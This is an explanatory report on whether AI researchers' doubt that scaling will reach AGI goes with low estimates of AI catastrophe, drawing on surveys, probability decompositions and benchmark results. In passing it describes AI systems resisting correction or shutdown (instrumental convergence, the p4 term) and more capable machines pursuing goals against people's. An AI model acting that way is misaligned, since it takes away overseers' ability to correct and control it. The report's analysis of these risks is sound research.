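# Doubt that current AI methods will reach general intelligence, and low estimates of AI catastrophe

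## Doubt about scaling, catastrophe estimates and how they could be linked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Over the past decade, AI has improved largely through scaling, which means putting more computing power and data into existing methods. Many AI researchers doubt that further scaling will produce AGI. Some of them also think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale.

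Doubting that scaling will produce AGI can lead someone to a low estimate of AI catastrophe, since AGI that is never built cannot cause one. But the two opinions don't always go together. A person may doubt scaling and still expect AGI by another route, and a person who expects AGI soon may think it will be easy to control.

### Terms

Nearly all leading AI systems come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. A neural network consists of simple processing units joined in layers. Engineers run examples through the network instead of writing rules for the task, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers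 combine edges into faces.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict text. They then refine it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that pass an automated check.

Scaling means improving AI by adding computing power and data, without new basic ideas. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Both clearly count as scaling. Better algorithms, which cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly two to six each year, are harder to classify, because there is no agreed point at which a better algorithm counts as a new basic idea. Since early 2025, gains have also come increasingly from the later stages of training and from letting models compute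 for longer before they answer. People who agree about all these developments can therefore still disagree about whether scaling produced the gains.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that AGI has no agreed definition, with opinions ranging from denial that anyone can ever reach it to speculation that some commercial models already have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes one common definition based on economic tasks, though which tasks qualify is somewhat vague, and another based on ten domains of human cognition, such as memory and perception. The choice of definition has a large effect on forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled forecast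 gave even odds by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the forecast gave even odds by 2116.

Those years are arrival dates, meaning the year by which a person thinks AGI has a given chance, usually 50%, of existing. Arrival dates also shift with the form of the question. Researchers can name a probability and ask for the year, or name a year and ask for the probability. For machines that can do every task, Grace and colleagues found a 50% point 17 years away with the first form and 34 years with the second.

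An agentic system, or AI agent, is AI that pursues goals by acting on its own over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists examples such as creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. Many accounts of AI catastrophe are mostly about agents, not software that only answers questions.

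A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The survey by Grace and colleagues included a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave high numbers, so an average can hide the very low estimates this report covers.

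A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe if people build AGI. Someone who puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 1% may think AGI is unlikely but deadly, or certain but almost harmless. The conditional estimate would be high in the first case and about 1% in the second.

### Three strengths of doubt

Doubt about scaling can mean that LLMs will not reach AGI, that current approaches will not, or that deep learning cannot. These claims have very different implications.

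The mildest kind of doubt is about LLMs. A panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, has a chapter on embodied AI, the school of thought that ties intelligence to a body acting in an environment. According to the chapter, an agent that only observes the world through text or video cannot learn to decide and act for itself, but there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied agents that perform at human level or better. A researcher can therefore dismiss learning from text alone and still expect AGI.

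Doubt about current approaches is broader, since it also covers the reasoning methods, tools and agent software that developers have built around LLMs. The scenarios for 2030 in the report by Bengio and colleagues include one in which gains within existing approaches hit fundamental limits soon after 2025, and another in which progress continues but slows because systems still cannot reliably learn new skills. Either outcome would vindicate this doubt and still leave room for a new idea in the 2030s. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. A researcher who doubted them in 2023 had not yet seen the reasoning systems of 2025, and may or may not regard those as the missing idea.

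People who doubt deep learning make the boldest claim, that no neural network that learns from data will be enough for AGI, whatever its design. They may expect AGI to need symbolic methods, in which programs apply explicit rules to explicitly represented knowledge. AGI is still possible on this view, perhaps through a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic methods.

Reports of expert opinion often don't distinguish between the claims. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* covered a 2025 AAAI poll in which 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The poll's question was broader than the headline, which mentions only language models. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked respondents whether they agreed with the statement "Existing ML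 [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI". Some could have taken "paradigms" to mean LLMs and others deep learning as a whole.

### Arrival multiplied by danger

A catastrophe estimate for this century breaks down as follows:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2100) + risk from AI short of AGI

The last term covers futures in which AGI has not arrived by 2100 and weaker AI causes the catastrophe anyway. The first product follows from the multiplication rule of probability, which doesn't require the two events to be independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes explicit for a similar case. The last term can be added to the product because the futures they cover cannot overlap. Anyone who accepts probabilities has to accept the identity and can only disagree about the numbers.

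Published calculations have the same shape, with the danger split into finer steps. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), p1 is the probability of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the whole economy) within a chosen period, and p2 the probability that such AI then takes over. The remaining steps concern whether the AI is badly aligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human ones (p3), and whether an AI with good goals nonetheless resists correction (p4). The formula is

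p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Both terms contain p1, so the total is p1 (arrival) multiplied by p2 × [p3 + (1 − p3) × p4] (danger). The formula has no term for weaker AI, so it counts a world without transformative AI as safe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a longer chain, multiplying six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. According to the paper, the figure would be higher for a later date, or if sufficiently advanced systems were assumed to exist.

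Now take some invented people, and leave AI short of AGI aside for the moment.

| Invented person | Chance of AGI by 2100 | Conditional estimate | Catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects scaling to work | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Doubts scaling, same view of the danger | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Doubts scaling, sees almost no danger | 60% | 0.17% | 0.1% |
| Doubts AGI altogether, same view of the danger | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

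Doubt strong enough to lower the chance of AGI this century from 95% to 60% lowers the catastrophe estimate only from 9.5% to 6%. To reach 0.1%, the doubter would also have to lower the chance of catastrophe given AGI from 10% to about 0.17%. In the 95-fold gap between 9.5% and 0.1%, the later arrival of AGI accounts for a factor of about 1.6 and the lower conditional estimate for a factor of 60. Delay alone can therefore explain small differences between people's estimates, but it cannot explain hundredfold ones unless the doubter is almost certain that AGI is more than seventy years away, which none of the three strengths of doubt implies.

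This result depends heavily on the date in the question. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of the software, hardware and social steps they thought necessary and got 0.4%. Anyone who accepts that figure and still puts the chance of catastrophe given such AGI at 10% gets 0.04% for a catastrophe from it by 2043. Doubt that AGI will arrive in time can therefore be enough on its own for a low estimate over twenty years, but over a century it would have to be doubt that AGI will be built at all.

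A later arrival of AGI can also lower the conditional estimate. It leaves more time for safety research, and an AGI that arrives in 2090 has only ten years to cause a catastrophe by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats as reasonable, already assumes that humanity will put significant effort into reducing the risk. If expecting AGI later halved the doubter's conditional estimate to 5%, their catastrophe estimate would be 3%, still thirty times 0.1%.

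The total risk of catastrophe is at least the risk from AI short of AGI, so a person who puts the total at 0.1% must think weaker AI contributes at most 0.1%. How plausible that is depends on how AGI and catastrophe are defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AGI to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so they would count any danger from superhuman but expensive AI as risk from AI short of AGI. Catastrophe can also be defined broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts over repeated rounds and gave more than a million deaths or a loss above $100 billion as examples of catastrophic harm. The experts put the chance of such harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. A person could agree with them and still put the chance of extinction near zero.

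### How the two beliefs could be linked

Doubt about scaling may lower a person's estimate of catastrophe by leading them to expect AGI later (second row of the table). Someone who thinks that LLMs are a dead end expects a search for new ideas that may take decades. Their estimate of catastrophe if AGI is built stays the same, apart from the modest effects of extra time.

Doubt may also lower the conditional estimate directly. A researcher may hold that if LLMs fail, AGI will have to come from a design with explicit goals and reasoning, which engineers will find easier to inspect and control. Or she may think that AGI will arrive gradually, leaving time to fix each failure. But the same doubt can support a higher estimate. If the missing piece is a single unknown idea, it could be discovered suddenly, and years of safety work on LLMs might not carry over to the new system. Anyone who argues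 that doubt lowers the conditional estimate therefore has to defend a view of what will replace scaling.

A third factor could produce both beliefs without either causing the other. Occupation is an obvious candidate, since people who worry about AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, where colleagues may also share optimistic forecasts about LLMs. Another is familiarity with safety research. Instrumental convergence, for example, is the idea that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A researcher who has never encountered this argument may give a low conditional estimate of catastrophe for that reason, and may doubt scaling only because most colleagues do.

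General caution about speculation could link the two views in a similar way. According to AAAI, the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and the AI community learned to avoid speculating about the future. A researcher who learned this caution may discount every dramatic claim about AI, including claims about what scaling will achieve and what AGI would do.

Finally, the two views may not be linked. A few famous people hold both and argue for them in public, which could make the views seem to go together. Among the thousands of less well-known researchers, those who doubt that current methods will reach general intelligence might give the same spread of catastrophe estimates as everyone else.

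### What would tell the links apart

Testing whether doubt about scaling is linked to low catastrophe estimates first requires asking the same people about both. If one poll finds that most researchers doubt scaling and another finds that most give low catastrophe estimates, the doubters may not be the people giving low estimates. Researchers can use paired answers to calculate a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two answers move together across people, with 0 meaning no linear link. Small samples can mislead, because even with no real link, 100 respondents will produce an r above 0.2 or below −0.2 by chance about one time in twenty. A value near 0 in a large and varied sample would be good evidence that no link exists.

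If a link does appear, one can compare people who expect AGI at the same time. Suppose researchers who all expect it around 2060 give the same catastrophe estimates whether or not they doubt scaling. Then the link arises because doubters expect AGI later. A statistic called partial correlation makes this comparison across a whole sample at once. A more direct method is to ask everyone to estimate the risk of catastrophe assuming AGI exists by a certain year. Doubters who still give lower answers have some reason other than delay.

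That reason could be the doubt itself or a third factor, and the two are harder to separate. Researchers can compare doubters and non-doubters within one occupation, or among people equally familiar with safety research, and see whether the gap in their catastrophe estimates closes. To test whether caution about speculation is the third factor, a survey could also ask about a dramatic forecast unrelated to AI, such as a permanent settlement on Mars by 2100. If the people who doubt scaling also give that forecast unusually low odds, such caution explains part of the gap.

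Surveying the same people repeatedly can show more than a single survey about whether expecting AGI later lowers catastrophe estimates, because expected arrival dates change as AI changes, while occupation and temperament mostly stay the same. If people come to expect AGI much sooner and their catastrophe estimates hardly change, then expecting a delay did little to keep those estimates low.

The reasons individual researchers give are also evidence about their own thinking, though people can form a view first and find the argument for it afterwards. A doubter who says AGI is too far off to worry about is relying on delay, while one who says engineers will simply build it to be safe is relying on catastrophe being unlikely even if AGI is built.

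## Polls on whether scaling current methods will reach AGI

A widely cited figure for doubt about scaling comes from a survey that AAAI published in March 2025. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey is good evidence that such doubt is common among academic AI researchers, but much weaker evidence of when they expect AGI or how dangerous they think it would be.

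### What AAAI asked

Scaling was one item in a long survey that accompanied an AAAI report on the future of AI. Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president at the time, selected 24 experienced AI researchers to write the report, which they worked on from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Its 17 chapters cover subjects such as reasoning, hardware, sustainability and geopolitics. AAAI staff surveyed the organization's wider community on the same topics, and each chapter includes a short summary of the answers.

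The summary for the AGI chapter gives the proportion who doubted scaling and quotes a few words of the question, but it doesn't say whether respondents saw an explanation of "current AI approaches". The phrase might mean only LLMs and the software built around them, or every AI method in use in 2025. The chapter interprets the answers broadly, as a sign of doubt that current machine learning paradigms are sufficient for general intelligence.

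"AGI" is just as open to interpretation. Rossi told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI". Two respondents who define it differently could give opposite answers about scaling even if they expect the same technology.

AAAI also asked respondents about their priorities, and 77% chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, which 23% chose. The Decoder reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place and that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop.

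These numbers are consistent with several views of catastrophe. A researcher might oppose a pause because she thinks AGI is harmless or decades away, or because she thinks no government could enforce a pause. Someone who prefers an acceptable balance of risks and benefits may fear AGI, or may just think it distracts from useful products.

The survey also covered ethics and safety. The summary of that chapter covers the most pressing ethical challenges (75% chose misinformation and about 59% privacy), resources for ethics research and ways of making AI safer. Neither the summary nor the published answers about AGI include an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, so readers cannot use the survey to check whether respondents who doubted scaling thought catastrophe less likely than the others did.

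### Who answered

Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About 20% were students. North America accounted for 53%, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. AAAI's description of the survey omits the number of people invited, so outsiders cannot calculate the response rate.

The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on embodied AI, and 36% those in the AAAI report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The ethics and safety chapter probably had about 160 respondents, since its percentages fit that total (58.75%, for example, is 94 out of 160).

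If a similar proportion answered the AGI questions, they had between about 150 and 260 respondents. For a result of 76%, the sampling error would be about seven percentage points either way in a random sample of 150, compared with four points in a sample of 475, so there would still be a clear majority in both cases.

Self-selection is a bigger problem, and the chapters on perception and on embodied AI both warn about it. People who choose to answer questions about AGI may be enthusiasts who think about it constantly or sceptics tired of hearing about it. The published results don't show which group was larger, so the bias could run in either direction.

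The high proportion of academics in the sample probably raises the 76% figure. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge University, suggested that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies pursuing them. If, for example, only half of AAAI's corporate respondents doubted scaling, about 82% of everyone else must have doubted it to give 76% overall. A sample split equally between the two groups would then have given 66%, still a majority.

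The contrast between academia and industry may be weaker than that, however. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Of those working in firms, 7% answered hype, compared with 4% of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if industry researchers were more optimistic. This result is a reason not to treat company researchers as uniformly optimistic, though worry about hype is not the same as doubt about scaling.

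AAAI's community may also be especially attached to symbolic methods. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques. The meaning of that percentage is unclear, since an LLM that writes and runs a program already combines a neural network with a symbolic system. But anyone who thinks half of the solution must be symbolic is unlikely to expect larger neural networks alone to succeed. A survey of people who train LLMs for a living might produce a different answer.

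### What the press made of it

Much of the coverage changed AAAI's wording. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models" (LLMs). TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough* referred to LLMs in the headline but kept AAAI's phrase in the text. Barfield quoted the phrase nearly word for word, but cited the result in support of a claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up LLMs will not be enough to reach human-level AI. Landymore's *Tip the Scales* stayed closer to AAAI's wording.

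Replacing the phrase with "large language models" makes the claim narrower but not false, since doubt about every current approach includes doubt about LLMs. However, readers could easily conclude that most respondents thought some other existing technique could lead to AGI, such as training robots by trial and error in huge simulated worlds. If respondents took the question literally, most of them doubted those techniques too.

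The difference would matter if AGI came from a hybrid system. Suppose that in 2030 someone builds it from an LLM, a search program and a great deal of trial-and-error training, all of which existed in 2025. Respondents who doubted only LLMs could claim to have been right, while those who doubted all current approaches would have been wrong. The two groups also have different reasons to expect a delay, since those who doubt only LLMs may think the right method already exists, while the others think it has yet to be invented.

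Other coverage overstated researchers' doubts about neural networks. According to Brodsky, most of the researchers surveyed believe that deep learning alone isn't enough for AGI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint from *Nature*, says AAAI asked whether neural networks alone will be enough to match human intelligence, and that the vast majority said no. The article appears to merge the question about scaling with the one about symbolic techniques, which concerned human-level reasoning. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" to the scaling question and still expect AGI from a new kind of neural network.

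Brodsky also described the survey as revealing "growing skepticism", although one survey cannot show growth. The closest earlier figure is the 17% of language researchers who agreed in 2022 that scaling would suffice, but they belonged to a narrower field and answered a different question.

A few outlets treated the view that scaling is not enough to reach AGI as a view that it has failed. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* said the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way, and Live Science wrote that most of the researchers believed companies had reached a dead end. Many respondents may think so, but others may have given the same answer because they think AGI requires both larger models and one ingredient that is still missing.

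Live Science wrongly reported that 79% of the survey's 475 respondents thought perceptions of AI's capabilities don't match reality. Only 36% of respondents answered the questions on that theme, so the 79% represents about 135 people, or 28% of all respondents.

### Other surveys and consultations

In December 2025, AAAI followed up its chapter on AGI with a video discussion among experts but did not repeat the poll. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American body that helps set directions for computing research, published *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) after a task force held discussions with AI researchers at AAAI's conference and then throughout March 2025. The authors present their own ideas in the report and do not speak for the researchers they consulted. Such consultations can turn up arguments that a questionnaire misses, but they cannot measure how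 many people accept those arguments.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is much larger than AAAI's, and its recruitment is easier to check. The team collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on a public repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 25% worked in the United States, so the sample is even more academic than AAAI's and more international.

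O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", without defining AGI or asking about scaling. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. This is compatible with AAAI's result, in which 76% doubted that scaling current methods would lead to AGI, because researchers may expect AGI to come by another route. If both samples represented the same population, at least 27% of researchers would have to think AGI is inevitable and also doubt scaling (51 + 76 − 100), which is more than a third of those who doubt scaling.

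That calculation is rough, because O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in June and July 2024, AAAI published in 2025, and both samples are made up of volunteers. Still, only a large error in one of the surveys would eliminate the overlap. Many people who doubt that scaling will reach AGI probably expect it to arrive by some other route.

In Field's 2025 survey, 27% of respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The share who endorsed existing methods, or at least did not call their success unlikely, was 17% in the 2022 survey and 24% in AAAI's. These similar results are some reassurance that AAAI's result isn't an accident of its sample. The reassurance is limited because "can produce" is a weaker claim than "is likely to produce", and a respondent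 who declines to agree with a statement has not necessarily rejected it.

### What a single question can measure

AAAI's figure of 76% is the share of respondents who called success unlikely, not the probability that scaling will fail. "Unlikely" could mean a 2% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. If the doubters put the chance of success at 20% on average and the others put it at 70%, the average across the whole sample would be 32%, which is high enough for a government or a company to plan for.

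The answers don't include arrival dates either. Three respondents could all tick "unlikely" even if one expects a new learning method within five years and AGI soon after, another thinks the field needs several discoveries and expects AGI in the 2080s, and the third thinks no machine will ever match human intelligence. All three doubt that scaling will be enough and count the same in AAAI's percentage, but only the last two have a reason to think AGI is a long way off.

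More detailed questions could have distinguished a respondent who expected a new idea to produce AGI in 2035 from one who expected AGI in 2085. AAAI could have asked for the year by which respondents thought AGI had an even chance of existing, and then how likely it was to come from present methods if it arrived by then.

In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. People may worry less about a technology that they doubt will exist. Respondents named only their greatest worry, though, so the figures leave out anyone who put the chance of extinction at 10% but worried more about misinformation. The comparison is also based on views about AGI in general, so it doesn't directly show whether people who doubt scaling worry less.

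Polls need separate questions about whether scaling will reach AGI and how likely an AI catastrophe is, because someone can doubt the first and still take the second seriously. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise AAAI's report, is an example. He told Live Science that the gains from scaling since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 had been "incremental and expensive". He also co-chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety, which sets out the argument that machines more capable than people would very likely pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that we would be unable to stop them.

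## The technical reasons for doubt and how they have fared

AAAI's March 2025 report gives technical reasons for doubting that current methods will reach AGI. According to The Decoder, the reasons are that AI systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, lack structured episodic memory, and are weak at causal reasoning and at interacting with the real world. Since then, AI has improved most at long tasks, and developers have partly made up for the missing memory with extra software. Continual learning and physical skill have improved much less.

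### Long-term planning

Planning far ahead means choosing early steps with later ones in mind. An engineer moving a company's customer records to a new database, for instance, must find every program that depends on the old one before switching it off. If she misses one on Monday, she may not notice until Thursday, when three days of work rest on the mistake.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is based on how long people took to do the same tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the sixtyfold rise. By then, Anthropic's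 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16.

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Measurement remains a problem, as the title of METR's account of the update indicates: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

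A model with a time horizon of a week couldn't necessarily do an employee's job for a week, because METR scores separate tasks. When a model writes software, failed tests also show it that something went wrong, so it can succeed through many quick repairs without planning well.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle. He compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that real work was messier and that AI completed much shorter tasks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Planning is a weaker obstacle than it was in 2025, but for work with no clear test of success, it has weakened less than METR's chart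 suggests.

### Continual learning

Continual learning means gaining new knowledge and skills while working, without losing old ones. An accountant who learns that a client wants invoices in euros will still know it a month later, and after a year will probably be a better accountant. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. It can use a correction within a conversation, but not in the next one unless other software has stored it. Further training can add the knowledge, but learning a new task often makes a neural network much worse at old ones.

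*Deep Learning with Python*'s chapter *Future of AI* compares a deep learning model to a database that stops changing when training ends, and argues that such models therefore struggle with anything new. François Chollet, who wrote the textbook, also devised ARC-AGI, a series of tests of unfamiliar problems. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. In July 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified a score of 92.5%.

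ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes as a test of whether AI agents can adapt "on the fly" to new interactive environments. People can solve every game. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

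That score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember between moves. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses memory features designed by OpenAI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. The lower score is the fairer comparison with other companies' models.

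These results are strong evidence against the claim that frozen models cannot handle novelty. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post from November 2025, makes the stronger claim that LLMs had made no progress at all on generalization, continual learning or hierarchical planning. The claim about generalization is very hard to reconcile with the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores.

The same results provide little evidence about continual learning, because neither harness changes the model's weights. Astra can work out the rules of a game as it plays, but without its notes it is no better at the next game. In *Continual Learning*, Henning cites Hendrycks and colleagues, who tried to score AI across the domains of human cognition and gave it zero for long-term memory and continual learning. Henning argues that forecasters can extrapolate from measured progress, but that here there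 is none to extrapolate from. His argument supports wide uncertainty about arrival dates, including early ones, and doesn't show that a solution is far away.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a related objection, that AI learns too slowly and inefficiently and that scaling will not fix this. Its author puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. Models do need far more text than any person reads in a lifetime. But once trained, they can sometimes learn from very little, as when they solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which give only a few examples each. The estimate leaves almost no room for that ability to extend to ordinary work.

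### Episodic memory

Episodic memory is the memory of particular events, including when, where and in what order they happened. A doctor uses it to recall that a patient reacted badly to a drug last spring, just after starting another medicine. Knowing in general that the two drugs can interact is a different kind of memory, and LLMs have a great deal of it. *Episodic memory in ai agents* (2025) mentions proposals for "AI scientists" that would form hypotheses, run experiments and store the results. Without the stored results, an AI scientist might repeat a failed experiment.

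Developers have found partial substitutes. One is to let the model read more at once. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a November ranking, lists nine of its top ten models with a context window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to hold several novels. Another substitute is software that saves notes, or shortens old material when the window fills up.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a model's settings can affect its score. Puzzled by the low scores of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed older material. Its score tripled with no further training. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

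OpenAI has a commercial interest in blaming the test for a low score. Still, the result supports the AAAI panel's view that missing memory limits models, and it shows that ordinary engineering can supply some of that memory. A saved transcript is not the structured memory the panel had in mind, because the model still has to find the relevant event and work out how it relates to others. That may be easy in a game of a few hundred moves, but probably not over a year of work with one client.

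### Causal reasoning

Causal reasoning means distinguishing what causes an effect from what merely accompanies it. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain. A system that has only learned that low readings and storms go together could forecast the weather well and still wrongly predict rain when someone pushes the needle down.

The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI's report argues that systems which only observe the world typically learn correlations, while an agent that acts can learn, test and revise causal models, and that a body is enough for this ability but not strictly necessary. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to act in an unfamiliar game and see what happens, so Astra's score of 62.7% is evidence that a model without a body can discover causes in a small artificial world.

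Causes are harder to find in the real world than in a game, which can be restarted to try something else. If patients who took a drug recovered sooner, the drug may have worked, or doctors may have given it to healthier patients. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes judging the next generation of models on causal inference, on reasoning about problems unlike their training data, and on long problems with many steps. ARC-AGI-2 and METR's horizons give some idea of progress on unfamiliar and long problems, but causal inference in realistic settings has no equally prominent measure. Causal inference may have become less of an obstacle, but the evidence is thin.

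### Interaction with the physical world

Physical interaction requires skills such as picking up an egg without breaking it, or noticing that a jar lid is stuck and gripping harder. AAAI's embodied AI chapter links these skills to common sense, much of which never appears in text because people take it for granted.

Robots have made some progress. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A factory is more demanding than a laboratory, where researchers can arrange the conditions, but a 96% success rate means about 40 failures in every thousand attempts, and a production line presents similar parts in a similar way all day. The panel's standard was human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include work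 in unfamiliar places such as a stranger's kitchen.

If AGI only has to match people at mental work, this obstacle may not delay it much. It matters more to researchers who think general intelligence has to grow out of acting in the world. They see success in mathematics or programming as weak evidence of progress towards AGI.

### High scores and open-ended work

Scores have risen most dramatically in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

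The scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. The corrections can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, removing them would have raised a 5% score to only about 9%.

Doubters reply that high benchmark scores do not prove general ability. AAAI's chapter on evaluation had already warned that test questions can leak into training data, that developers can tune systems to a test, and that success in one domain may not carry over to another. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work tasks, which leaves open whether Astra meets the economic standard in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

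Research is a good test of this reply because it includes deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The papers' authors may also have preferred their own approach to a question they had spent months on.

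METR's November update suggests the same about newer models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report on tasks that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

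The article attributes the pattern to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can check a proof or a program in seconds, so training can reward the model millions of times. It cannot easily check whether a research direction was a good choice, which may not be clear for years.

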